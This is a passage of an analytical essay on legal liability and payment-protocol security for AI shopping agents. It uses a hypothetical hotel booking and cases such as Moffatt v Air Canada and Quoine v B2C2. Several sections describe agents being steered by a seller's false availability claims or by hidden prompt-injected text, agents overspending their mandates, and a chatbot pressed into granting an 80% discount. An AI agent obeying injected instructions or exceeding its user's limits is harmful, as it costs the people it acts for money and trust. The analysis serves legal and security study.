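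Version 0.2 of AP2 has since tied each closed mandate to one exact offer, which deals with redirection. An agent can still sign two different closed mandates under one open mandate, and Aviv and colleagues still list this in their catalogue. If each closed mandate has its own one-time number, both purchases pass because both numbers are new. To prevent Maya's double booking, the verifier has to mark the open mandate as used, and both bookings have to go through verifiers that share a list of used mandates.

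That list has to last as long as the mandate. Lan and colleagues' system normally deletes a number after 60 seconds, and their largest test stored about 100,000 numbers in 12 megabytes, or 120 bytes each. If every buyer's mandate lasted four days, as Maya's roughly does, a service with 10,000 transactions a second would have to store about 3.5 billion numbers in over 400 gigabytes. A payment network could store that much, but an individual hotel would probably have to rely on one.

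Limiting a mandate to a single use also doesn't help when someone lies to the agent. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop an attacker who manipulates a legitimate agent into using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose. The 145-euro booking happens only once, at the right hotel, so it passes both checks.

### Stolen keys and compromised providers

All of these checks assume that the keys are in the right hands. What an attacker gains from a stolen key depends on which key it is:

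| Key under the attacker's control | What the attacker can sign | What still limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's key | Purchases under any open mandate the attacker also has | The sellers, amounts and dates that Maya approved |
| Maya's own key | New open mandates with any limits, naming any agent | Her bank's other controls |
| The agent provider's key | Open mandates that appear to have users' consent | Other controls on the payment, until hotels and wallets stop trusting the provider |
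| The hotel's key | Offers and checkout receipts in the hotel's name | The limits in the buyer's mandates |

AP2's limits work best against theft of the agent's key, because a thief would gain little from paying Maya's three hotels unless one of them was involved in the theft.

*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a blockchain system for agents' payments and argues that a stolen agent key gives a thief no authority without the credential signed by the user. That is true if the thief has only the key, but the proposal also lets the agent store the user's signed mandate, and AP2's agents keep their open mandates too. Someone who takes over the computer where the agent runs may therefore get both the key and the mandate.

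Acharya also suggests running the agent in protected hardware that can prove nobody has changed the agent's code. This makes it harder to steal the key or replace the software. It doesn't help against the false claim about room A, because the original code reads that claim and acts on it as designed. Acharya bases the security analysis on reasoning, without experiments, and concedes that an agent can still behave badly within its permitted scope.

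AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the document on how users delegate authority, lets hotels and wallets trust an agent provider to sign for its users. That trust makes a compromised provider more dangerous, because an attacker with the provider's signing key could write mandates for any of its customers and name the attacker's own agent in them. A hotel can't tell from the signature how well the provider guarded the key.

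Known misuse of the provider's key would also cast doubt on genuine purchases. Customers who did approve their limits could plausibly deny having done so, and the provider's login and screen records might be on the same compromised systems. If each user's wallet has its own key, a stolen wallet normally casts doubt only on that user's mandates. But the wallet's issuer is then a shared point of failure, since whoever controls it may be able to issue false credentials.

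It also matters when a mandate was signed. Suppose a thief takes Maya's key on Tuesday. A mandate she signed on Monday should still count as hers, but the thief can write Monday's date on a new one, because the signer fills in the date. Her bank could tell the two apart if it had received and logged the genuine mandate on Monday. Aviv and colleagues warn that after a company replaces its keys, nobody may be able to reconstruct which keys verifiers trusted on a given day unless someone saved that information at the time.

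## When does apparent authority bind a person to what their software did?

Casa Verde may have a valid signature for the booking and still have to show that the booking binds Maya. When a human books for someone else, courts apply agency law, the rules on when one person's act changes another person's legal position. These rules are easiest to follow with a human agent, so the example starts with Maya sending Rui, a travel agent, and later replaces him with software.

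### How Rui could bind Maya

The definitions here follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). American courts widely treat the Restatement, a summary of case law, as authoritative. Most of the definitions depend on a "manifestation", which is anything a person says or does that expresses a wish or consent to others.

Rui has actual authority to book if, at the time, he reasonably believes from Maya's manifestations that she wants him to. The authority is express if she told him to book and implied if booking follows from the task. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an employer who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although other carriers charge $100 and $75. The employer stressed the urgency and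 left the method open, so the assistant probably had implied authority to choose FedEx.

Rui has apparent authority if Casa Verde reasonably believes, because of something Maya did, that he may act for her. In the English case *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director ran a property company as if he were its managing director and hired a firm of architects. The board had never appointed him to that post, but the other directors knew what he was doing and let him continue. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract. Lord Justice Diplock explained that when a company lets someone act in its business, it represents to outsiders who see him doing so that he has the authority usual for that role. The representation must come from someone with actual authority over the business, and it must lead the outsider to make the contract.

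Estoppel applies to a person who made no such manifestation but intentionally or carelessly caused the hotel's belief. It also applies to someone who knew of the belief, knew that others might act on it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The hotel must have changed its position to its detriment, for instance by turning away another guest.

Maya ratifies a booking that Rui had no authority to make if she later accepts it. In a June 2026 post on AI agents, the law firm FKKS describes ratification as knowingly accepting the benefits of the unauthorized act.

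Rui can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. Under the US Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency*, the alleged agent's own acts are never enough. In 1986, the House of Lords similarly required words or conduct from the employer in *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas SA (‘The Ocean Frost’)*.

Even a real manifestation by the principal may convey too little to create apparent authority. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a seller of old railcars who received an order from a man with a Recovery Express email address. The buyer took the railcars, his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express, which had given the buyer the address. The court dismissed the claim in 2006. The address showed some connection with the company, but if that were enough to show authority, a night watchman with company email could bind the company to the same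 contracts as its president.

DeMott contrasts this with *Kidd v Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which a record company hired singers for recitals that compared live voices with recordings. The company had told its agent to offer payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the agent promised a singer ordinary, unconditional payment. The company had to honour the promise, because singers had no reason to suspect a restriction that was unknown in their trade.

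### Software cannot agree to be an agent

Replacing Rui with software creates a problem, because a legal agent is a person who agrees to act for the principal and under their control. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook author, excludes computer programs even when they serve as intermediaries. Desai and Riedl add that software can't consent and doesn't fear the penalties that discipline human agents. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues also find it unclear who the principal is, since the company that trained the model, its host, the app's developer and the user all shape what the agent does.

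One answer is to apply the doctrine by analogy. Apparent authority suits this better than actual authority does, because it depends on the principal's conduct and the hotel's belief. The Restatement's definition covers "an agent or other actor", although a court could still read "actor" as meaning a person. *Agents Aren’t Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, calls protecting third parties a major and often overlooked goal of agency law. Desai and Riedl point out that without that protection, principals could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones. For example, Maya could keep her room if prices in Lisbon rose, but blame her software for the booking if they fell.

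The other answer is that the software is a tool and its output is Maya's own act. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user is in the same position as with any other faulty tool. Several statutes on automated contracts take a similar view.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, objects that descriptions of software as a machine that simply follows its programming are out of date, because today's agents interpret open-ended instructions and can deceive people. That is a good reason to doubt the typewriter comparison, but it doesn't show that the hotel should bear the loss, since it was Maya who chose to use an unpredictable tool.

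The two answers often lead to the same result, but they can differ when the agent exceeds a limit that the hotel couldn't see. On the tool view, a 400-euro booking is Maya's act, much as if she had typed the wrong number, and she would need a rule on mistakes to get out of it. On the agency analogy, the hotel must first show that something she did made it reasonable to believe the agent had authority. The analogy seems to suit a buyer who signs limits better, because it considers what the seller knew about them.

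Neither answer provides someone to sue in Rui's place. If Rui exceeded his authority, the hotel might recover its loss from him, but it couldn't recover it from software, which has no money. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, suggest that the company operating a shopping agent might be the customer's legal agent. A court would look at the company's terms and how the customer set up the software. If the company were Maya's legal agent, it would owe her loyalty and care, and she might have a claim against it for a bad booking. Desai and Riedl expect such companies to disclaim perfect performance in their terms of service.

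### A chatbot that promises too much

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A linked page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied in time and did not get the reduced fare.

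The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on the basis of negligent misrepresentation, although writers often cite it as a case of apparent authority and FKKS discusses it under agency law. The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. The tribunal never considered whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules. It called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website", which is closer to the tool view.

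Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, so the tribunal awarded him the difference of $650.88 as damages. Enforcing the chatbot's promise would have given him about the same sum, but the two approaches can produce very different results. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount on an order worth thousands of pounds. If the chatbot had apparent authority, the customer could demand the goods at the discounted price. A claim for misrepresentation would normally cover only what he lost by relying on the chatbot, and the business had already refunded his deposit.

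Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should cover such chatbots because a business chooses to put them on its official customer-service channel. This argument is persuasive for an ordinary question about refunds, but much weaker for this customer, who reportedly spent an hour pressing the chatbot to raise the discount and could hardly have believed that the owner had approved the result.

### A shopping agent that buys too much

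Maya's agent doesn't appear on a website that she runs, so the hotel has less evidence of what she allowed it to do. The hotel can't rely much on *Moffatt* either, because an agent that books a room may have said nothing false.

The Australian case *Williams Group v Crocker* shows how hard it can be to prove that an individual gave someone apparent authority. Crocker was a director of a company that bought building materials on credit. Another director had set up an online account for applying the directors' signatures to documents, and somebody used it to put Crocker's signature on a personal guarantee of the company's debts. Crocker had never changed the account's password, but according to Allens' *e signature a case study but not a test case* (2016), the court held that leaving it unchanged was not a representation of authority to the supplier. The supplier relied on cases in which a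 company gives its staff apparent authority by the way it is organised, but those cases did not apply to an individual.

A similar problem arose in the New Jersey case *Justin Gayles et al vs Sky Zone*. A third party signed a trampoline park's waiver on behalf of a parent, whose child then broke a leg. The park argued that it had reasonably believed the signer had authority, but an appeal court refused to enforce the waiver on the evidence before it.

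### What Maya showed the hotel

Maya's decision to use an agent is not enough to create apparent authority, because Casa Verde didn't see her make it. The hotel saw only a request from software, and the statement that the software was acting for her came from the software itself.

Giving the agent a login and a card is stronger evidence, because Maya, unlike Crocker, deliberately handed over her credentials so that the software could buy things. A working card suggests that the software may pay for something on her behalf, but it doesn't show that the software may accept a nonrefundable room. Amazon and Perplexity have gone to court over a separate question, whether a user's password entitles an agent to enter a website at all.

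Earlier purchases can support either implied actual authority or apparent authority. FKKS suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a type of task may give it implied actual authority to do it again. For apparent authority, the seller must also know about those purchases, so a hotel that had never heard of Maya could not rely on them. But if the agent had booked Casa Verde three times and Maya had stayed and paid each time, the hotel would be in much the same position as the architects in *Freeman and Lockyer*.

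A signed mandate is the best candidate because it comes from Maya, names the agent's key, and is meant to tell sellers what the agent may do. But if the agent's provider signs on its own servers, as AP2 allows, the representation comes from the provider. The hotel would then have to prove that Maya had authorized the provider to make it for her, which brings back the questions about its login and screen records.

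The hotel's belief may also be hard to establish if its own software accepted the booking and no employee looked at it. The Singapore courts faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over trades between two computer programs.

If the agent fills in an ordinary web form without revealing that it is software, the hotel may think Maya typed the request herself. The hotel then has no belief about an agent's authority, so the tool view or estoppel fits the case better than apparent authority does.

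### Do visible limits protect Maya?

A seller that has read a limit can't reasonably believe that the agent may exceed it. isurv's summary of *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, an English case from 1974, describes an auction catalogue which stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make any representation about the property. A bidder who had read this would have had trouble claiming to rely on the auctioneers' authority to make one. An open mandate can give the same kind of warning. If it expired on Friday and the agent used it at a hotel on Saturday, the hotel would have the expiry date in its own records.

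Under AP2, the seller's software is supposed to check the limits before accepting the booking. A seller that receives the mandate and skips the check has chosen not to know what it contains, so the objection that nobody reads these files is weak.

But if the hotel doesn't know about Maya's 300-euro ceiling, she will find it hard to argue that the hotel should have respected it. Like the restriction on the singers' pay, her ceiling may be binding between her and her agent but not against the hotel. A 400-euro booking at 200 euros a night would probably look normal to a Lisbon hotel, though a 4,000-euro suite might not.

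Maya could reply that the hotel had notice of the ceiling through its payment processor, which sees it. Agency law can treat what a legal agent knows as known to the principal, so the hotel may have notice if the processor acts as its legal agent when it checks the mandate. That would depend on the hotel's contract with the processor. But it would be odd if Maya could hide the ceiling from the hotel and also hold the hotel to it. A hotel that processes its own payments does see the ceiling, so it can't claim that it didn't know about it.

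Visible limits can also work against Maya. Her mandate lists Casa Verde and includes no rule about cancellation, so the hotel has good reason to think that a nonrefundable room is acceptable. The hotel can't be sure that she wants this room, but it can reasonably believe that the agent is authorized to choose it.

So it's worth including words that software can't check. If a product description in Verifiable Intent included "quiet" and the hotel received it, Maya could argue that the hotel had notice of her wish when it sold her a room above a nightclub. A court might decide that nobody expects a hotel to read an optional field. But code doesn't have to be able to test a warning meant for a human, and Maya's position would be better than if the word had been lost on Monday.

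If Maya tells her agent on Tuesday to stop, its actual authority ends once it has notice. Under the Restatement, its apparent authority continues until the seller can no longer reasonably believe the agent has actual authority. A hotel that receives an unexpired mandate on Wednesday may therefore still be able to enforce the booking, unless it knew of the cancellation or should have checked for one. If sellers come to check revocation lists routinely, a hotel that doesn't check will find it harder to show that its belief was reasonable.

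### The five Lisbon failures

A thief who uses Maya's stolen key is not her agent. According to Clayton Utz's *The legal ramifications of a falsely applied electronic signature*, Australian law starts from the position that a document signed without the named person's authority is void. The other party may still rely on apparent authority, estoppel or ratification. The hotel's best argument would be that Maya was careless with the key, or that she knew about the theft and stayed silent while others relied on her signature. Even then, the hotel must show that it changed its position to its detriment, which would be difficult if it resold the room on Thursday at the same price.

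When the agent spends 400 euros, it lacks actual authority because Maya set a lower limit. Apparent authority depends on whether the hotel knew of the limit or had reason to suspect one. This dispute shouldn't normally arise under AP2, since the credential provider should refuse the payment. If the provider mistakenly approves it, Maya may have to honour the booking and seek the money from the provider.

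The room above the nightclub is harder to classify. Kolt notes that a legal agent must interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. If the reviews complained about noise, Rui could hardly have believed that Maya wanted that room, so he would have lacked actual authority to book it. Software has no such beliefs, so a court would have to ask what a reasonable person in its place would have understood. The hotel could still rely on apparent authority if nothing it received included the word "quiet". Maya's words would then help her only in a claim against the agent's supplier.

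The result changes if the hotel planted the text that misled the agent. If Casa Verde falsely marked the cheaper room as full, it can't reasonably rely on a choice it caused by lying, even though the price was within Maya's limit. Maya could also use the ordinary rules on fraud, as if the hotel had lied to Rui. The hidden instruction that makes an agent accept a higher price for the same room is an even clearer case. Cheong and colleagues observe that outsiders can influence a human agent with arguments or bribes, while a prompt injection lets them alter the software's reasoning from within.

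If a stranger planted the text, perhaps in a review on a booking site, the hotel may be innocent and its belief may be reasonable. Maya would then probably have to honour the booking. The result depends on who wrote the text and what the hotel knew about it, but AP2's mandates and receipts record neither.

Apparent authority is most useful to the hotel when Maya falsely denies giving the instruction, because the hotel usually can't find out what she told her agent but can prove what she showed to outsiders. DeMott suggests that in some apparent-authority cases the agent may really have had permission, but the other side couldn't prove it after the principal came to regret the deal. If Maya signed the mandate with her own key, the hotel can rely on the mandate without recovering Monday's conversation, though it still has to connect the key to her.

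### When silence becomes acceptance

On Wednesday afternoon, Casa Verde emails a confirmation that states the room, the price of 280 euros and that the booking is nonrefundable. Maya reads it that evening but waits until Friday to complain that her agent had no authority. Her silence may amount to ratification, because a person who knows about an unauthorized booking and objects to it would normally say so. Her case would be weaker still if she had used the confirmation to apply for a visa or had stayed in the room.

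Ratification requires knowledge, though, and sending an email doesn't prove that anyone read it. In Crocker's case, the signature service sent email notifications when someone used a director's signature, but the court found that he didn't know about the guarantee and so had not ratified it. IDM's *Court rules that uploaded electronic signature did not download a loan guarantee* reports that the court was sympathetic to the view that people needn't read every email and attachment they receive. If Maya was offline until Friday, her two days of silence are very weak evidence of ratification.

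If the message contained only "Your Lisbon trip is booked", Maya could have read it without learning that she would lose her money if she cancelled. She can't accept the room and reject its cancellation terms once she knows about both, but she can argue that she never accepted a term nobody had told her about.

An agent that manages Maya's inbox might also read the confirmation, file it under "Travel" and mark it as read before she has seen it. Agency law often attributes a human agent's knowledge to the principal, but it would be hard to argue that Maya knowingly accepted a booking because the software that made it had also read the receipt. Providers could avoid much of this doubt by showing her the price and cancellation terms on a trusted surface, asking her to choose "keep" or "object", and recording when she answered.

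## How do laws on automated contracts assign a machine's act to a person?

Apparent authority depends on what Maya showed the hotel, which may be very little. Under statutes on automated contracts, the result depends instead on whose software made the booking. The main American one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start a transaction or respond to messages without a human reviewing each step. Maya's shopping agent and the hotel's booking software both fit that definition. A Lisbon booking would probably fall under a European country's law, but UETA is a clear example of this kind of rule.

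### A contract that no human read

Under section 14 of UETA, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person who takes a step they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal. According to the drafters' official comments, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. So Maya can't get out of the booking just because she was offline on Wednesday. But section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so it doesn't settle whether "nonrefundable" is one of them.

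Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature counts as Maya's if it was her act. According to the comments, her acts include those of her human agents and those of her software, which they treat as her tool. One example is a computer that orders goods when the stock level meets preset conditions. The hotel may prove that the act was Maya's "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works.

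A security procedure is a way to check who sent something or whether it has changed, such as a password or encryption. UETA gives these procedures no automatic effect, so a strong one is just more persuasive evidence than a weak one. The court in the Dillard's case applied Kansas's version of this rule to the employee's disputed click. Casa Verde could offer as evidence the signature on Maya's mandate and her bank's record that the key was hers. If a thief had used the key, the signature and record would still be evidence against her, but the booking wouldn't be her act.

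Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes they make at an online checkout, but buyers who leave the purchase to a software agent mostly lose this right. Suppose Maya uses the hotel's website herself, types 20 nights instead of 2, and gets no chance to correct the error. She can undo the booking if she promptly tells the hotel, takes reasonable steps to return anything she received, and hasn't benefited from the booking. The hotel's terms can't take this right away. However, it applies only to an individual's error in dealing with another person's electronic agent. Maya therefore can't use it if her own agent enters 20 nights, because no individual made the error, or if she types 20 when instructing her agent, because she wasn't dealing with the hotel's.

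Section 10 also covers messages that are changed in transit. If both sides agreed on a procedure for detecting changes and only one followed it, that side can avoid the effect of any change the other would have caught by following it. Suppose someone raises Maya's limit from 150 to 450 euros after she signs. If the hotel had agreed to check signatures but skipped the check, it couldn't hold her to the higher limit.

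UETA leaves other errors to the general law of mistake. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* lets a party cancel a contract because of its own mistake only if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the deal materially worse for that party, and was not a risk it had taken on. Enforcing the contract would also have to be unconscionable, or the other side must have had reason to know of the mistake or have caused it.

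The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars denying a contract legal effect solely because electronic agents helped to form it, "so long as" their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN doesn't define when an action is attributable. It removes one objection to Maya's booking, but the hotel still needs section 9 or some other rule to connect the booking to her.

### Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law

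The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. The Model Law covers deterministic systems, which always give the same output for the same input, and non-deterministic ones, such as an agent run by a language model. Like UETA, it prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7, its rule on attribution, has four paragraphs.

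Under paragraph 1, the parties' own agreement takes priority. If Maya and the hotel have both accepted a booking platform's rules for deciding whose act a booking is, those rules apply between them.

Without such an agreement, paragraph 2 attributes the act to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the act, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is usual in the trade. Maya deployed the agent and would sleep in the room. The company that supplies the agent controls more of its behaviour, but the guide distinguishes operating a system from using it, so the booking is most likely hers. She doesn't have to know what the agent did at each step, and a court doesn't have to establish her state of mind.

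If a travel agency used the software to serve Maya, the booking might be the agency's act, and agency law would then determine whether the booking bound her.

Under paragraph 3, a surprising result alone doesn't defeat attribution. If the agent spends 400 euros, the booking is still Maya's act, even if the amount surprises her.

Under paragraph 4, attribution identifies the person behind the software's output, but other law decides the consequences. A court could attribute the 400-euro booking to Maya and still let her cancel it because of a mistake. UNCITRAL's guide also separates attribution from authentication, so article 7 doesn't help determine whether Maya or a thief gave the instruction. If a thief used the software, paragraph 2 attributes the output to the thief. But in some cases, UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce lets a recipient rely on a message as the named sender's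 even after proof that someone unauthorized sent it.

### When the other side may not rely on the act

Article 8 is an optional exception for countries that want a specific rule on unexpected acts. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the hotel may not rely on something Maya's agent did if two conditions hold:

- Maya could not reasonably have expected the act.
- The hotel knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

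Suppose the agent books forty rooms for one traveller on the same night. Maya couldn't reasonably have expected that, and a hotel would see that something had gone wrong. The 400-euro booking probably meets only the first condition, because the hotel doesn't know her ceiling.

The first condition depends on what a reasonable person in Maya's position could have expected when the agent acted. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected act as one that leads to a contract the party would have refused or made only on fundamentally different terms. If everyone knows that agents often misread instructions, Maya could have expected that mistake, so publicity about bad agents might have the odd effect of weakening her protection.

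Article 8 covers programming errors, transmission errors, interference by third parties, and systems that work as designed but produce a strange result, so it applies to many prompt injections. It doesn't specify who has to prove the two conditions, and Maya may find it hard to show what a hotel's software or staff should have known.

It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. UNCITRAL's country-by-country overview of enactments of its model laws, issued on 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026), has no column for this one. The 1996 Model Law had more than 90 enactments when UNCITRAL adopted the new text. The Commonwealth's Model Law on Digital Trade is meant to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts (Slaw, *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*). Russia's economy ministry has proposed its own rules for deals made by AI agents, to be introduced as an experimental legal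 regime (Kommersant, *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами*, 2026).

### European rules for consumers and terms for businesses

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European legislation, has written separate texts for consumers and businesses. Its members adopted model rules on consumers' "digital assistants" on 15 April 2025, according to the institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). These rules treat the assistant's acts as the consumer's by default but allow exceptions. They also regulate the company that supplies the assistant, whereas UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves that to other law.

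The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* outlines the main consumer protections. Article 6 requires the supplier to let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant does, or opt out entirely. Other articles deal with conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn users if it learns that a trading partner is problematic. Article 22 limits when the assistant's acts count as the consumer's.

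A confirmation requirement would stop the agent from booking while Maya was offline. Under an objection model, the agent would presumably announce the booking and go ahead unless she objected, which raises the same doubts about silence as ratification does. Maya could rely on these model rules only if a legislature adopted them.

Businesses can write their own attribution rules into contracts without waiting for a statute. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers draft terms that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Under the draft, a system's action counts as the act of the business that uses it. The draft also gives three possible definitions of an "unexpected outcome".

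The definitions can lead to different results. Suppose Maya's employer has a contract with Casa Verde that lets the employer's software book rooms for up to 150 euros a night. The employer has also told the software to look for quiet rooms.

| What makes an outcome unexpected | A room at 200 euros | A room above a nightclub | A 145-euro room chosen because of a lie about a 110-euro one |
|---|---|---|---|
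| It falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Yes | No, unless the contract requires quiet rooms | Probably not |
| The parties could not reasonably have expected it | Probably | Arguable | Arguable |
| It departs from the user's own parameters or objectives | Yes | Yes, if "quiet" counts as an objective | Yes, if the user asked for the cheapest suitable room |

The last definition protects the employer's wishes best, because it can include a word that no software checked. It also puts more risk on the hotel, which may never have seen the employer's settings. Article 8 protects the hotel better, because it takes into account what the hotel knew. A business that accepts the last definition should ask for a dated copy of the other side's settings. Otherwise it may have to trust a record that the other side produces after the deal has gone wrong.

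The draft also offers four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome. Under the first, the user is not bound. Under the second, the user objects promptly, and both parties review what happened and may agree to release the user. Under the third, the user must promptly give notice that they reject or accept the act. Under the fourth, the user must promptly give notice of a rejection and is bound if they miss the deadline. But the draft doesn't say when the time for notice starts. For an absent user, it would be fairer to count from when the user could have learned of the act.

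### Quoine v B2C2: ether at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered an unexpected trade between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had failed to update some of its systems, its own program stopped supplying orders to its ether–bitcoin market, leaving few orders there. Quoine's software then calculated that some customers no longer had enough collateral for their loans and automatically placed orders to buy ether with their bitcoin.

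Maxime Boonen, a founder of B2C2, had programmed its software to offer ether at a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each when market data was missing. This was about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin, but the exchange had no better offers. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's contract that made completed orders irreversible. Quoine replied that the sales were void because the customers had bought by mistake.

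Under Singapore's common law, one side's mistake voids a contract only if the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about it. The same court had applied this rule to humans in *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall* (2005), where a website offered laser printers worth 3,854 Singapore dollars for 66. The buyers lost because they knew the price was an error. In *Quoine*, the price was much further from the market, but no human on either side knew about the trades when they happened.

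B2C2's program was deterministic, so what it did on 19 April followed from what its programmer, Boonen, had written earlier. The majority therefore asked whether, at any time between writing the program and the trades, he had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if its data failed.

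The customers had assumed that the exchange would never trade for them at such a price. The majority treated this as a mistake about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the sale, because the software had bought at exactly the price on offer. Quoine's defence therefore failed on this ground too, and it lost the contract claim by four judges to one, though it won its appeal against a separate finding that it held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2.

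Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that a serious computer error had occurred, so Mance would have allowed the reversal. On this view, the fact that nobody had been watching when B2C2's program made the sale didn't entitle B2C2 to keep the profit.

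Mance has the better argument about the price. If courts consider only what a programmer knew in advance, a company can profit from errors that any human trader would have recognised. The majority's strongest reply is that Quoine had promised completed trades were irreversible, and traders rely on that promise when they hedge one trade with another. An exchange that wants to cancel obvious errors can include a rule for that in its terms, as some do.

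Article 8 might not have changed the result. The customers couldn't reasonably have expected software to pay 250 times the market price on their behalf. But UNCITRAL's guide doesn't settle whether B2C2 needed to know that at the time of the trade or could learn it later, and that could decide the case. A court might also treat the promise that trades were irreversible as an agreement to exclude article 8.

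The majority's test is harder to apply to Maya's agent. Nobody wrote a rule that made it choose Casa Verde, and the people who trained its language model knew nothing about her trip. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine a user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the matter to judges. Unlike Boonen's program, which left no comparable text, a language model can also write about a price before accepting it. If Casa Verde mistakenly offered a suite for 3 euros and the agent's log included the words "probably a pricing error", the hotel would want to treat this as Maya's knowledge.

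### Is use a good substitute for intent?

Under UETA and article 7, attributing the agent's act to Maya depends mostly on whether she used this software for this task, not on what she wanted. Her use of the software is much easier to establish, because the hotel can't see her wishes but may be able to prove that she set up the agent, gave it a card and stood to benefit. She could also have chosen another agent or set narrower limits, whereas the hotel had no control over her software. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of a new article by DeMott, Mik (2026) agrees with DeMott that agents are tools whose ability to act independently makes no legal difference.

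The rule also ensures that a human or a company is responsible for the act. Without it, people who used less predictable agents would have more freedom to back out of contracts.

However, Maya has much less control over her agent than the owner of an automatic ordering system has over that system. UETA's drafters mostly had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions, though their comments anticipated programs that learn and left courts room to adapt. Maya can't inspect the model, test it on thousands of bookings or stop its supplier from changing it overnight. The supplier can do all three, but article 7 doesn't make the supplier responsible to the hotel.

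UNCITRAL's guide bases article 8 on the principle that a party who uses an automated system in its trade-related activities bears the risk of what the system does. This principle fits B2C2, which chose its fallback price and made money from automated trading, better than it fits someone on holiday. The Model Law applies to consumers, but consumer protection law takes precedence over it. That law may soon change in the European Union, where the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026).

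Attributing a machine's act to the person who uses it seems right as a starting point, because someone has to be responsible for the booking and the hotel can't investigate every buyer's wishes. Consumers need stronger exceptions to this rule, and a claim against the supplier that the terms of service can't remove. The rule also proves very little about intent, since a court can attribute the booking to Maya without learning whether she wanted it.

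### The nightclub room and the steered booking

Maya would probably have to keep the room above the nightclub. Under UETA, the programs formed a contract, her agent's act counts as hers, and the right to correct an individual's error doesn't apply. The general law of mistake is unlikely to help, because the hotel had no reason to know that she wanted quiet, and 280 euros for a noisy room is hardly unconscionable. The hotel could also argue that she took the risk by letting software choose a room she hadn't seen. Article 7 leads to the same result, and article 8 doesn't help her because the hotel lacked the knowledge it requires.

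If her agent had sent the hotel the word "quiet", the argument about notice would help her under both laws, as it does against apparent authority.

The steered booking is still Maya's act, even if Casa Verde's page falsely listed the 110-euro room as full. She used the software to book a room, and the booking is attributed to her even if she didn't expect the result. To get out of it, she would have to rely on a rule about the hotel's conduct.

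American mistake law seems to offer Maya a defence, because it helps a party whose mistake the other side caused. But a mistake is a false belief, and on Wednesday Maya had no belief about the cheaper room. She only assumed in general that her agent would receive honest information. The majority in *Quoine* treated a similar assumption as a mistake about something other than the contract's terms, so her defence could fail in Singapore even though the hotel had lied.

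A claim for misrepresentation fits better, provided the court accepts that a lie to Maya's software can mislead her. The court should accept this, because if the agent's acceptance counts as Maya's, a false statement that produced it should count as a statement to her. Otherwise, the hotel could hold her to the agent's acceptance and still argue that it had deceived nobody.

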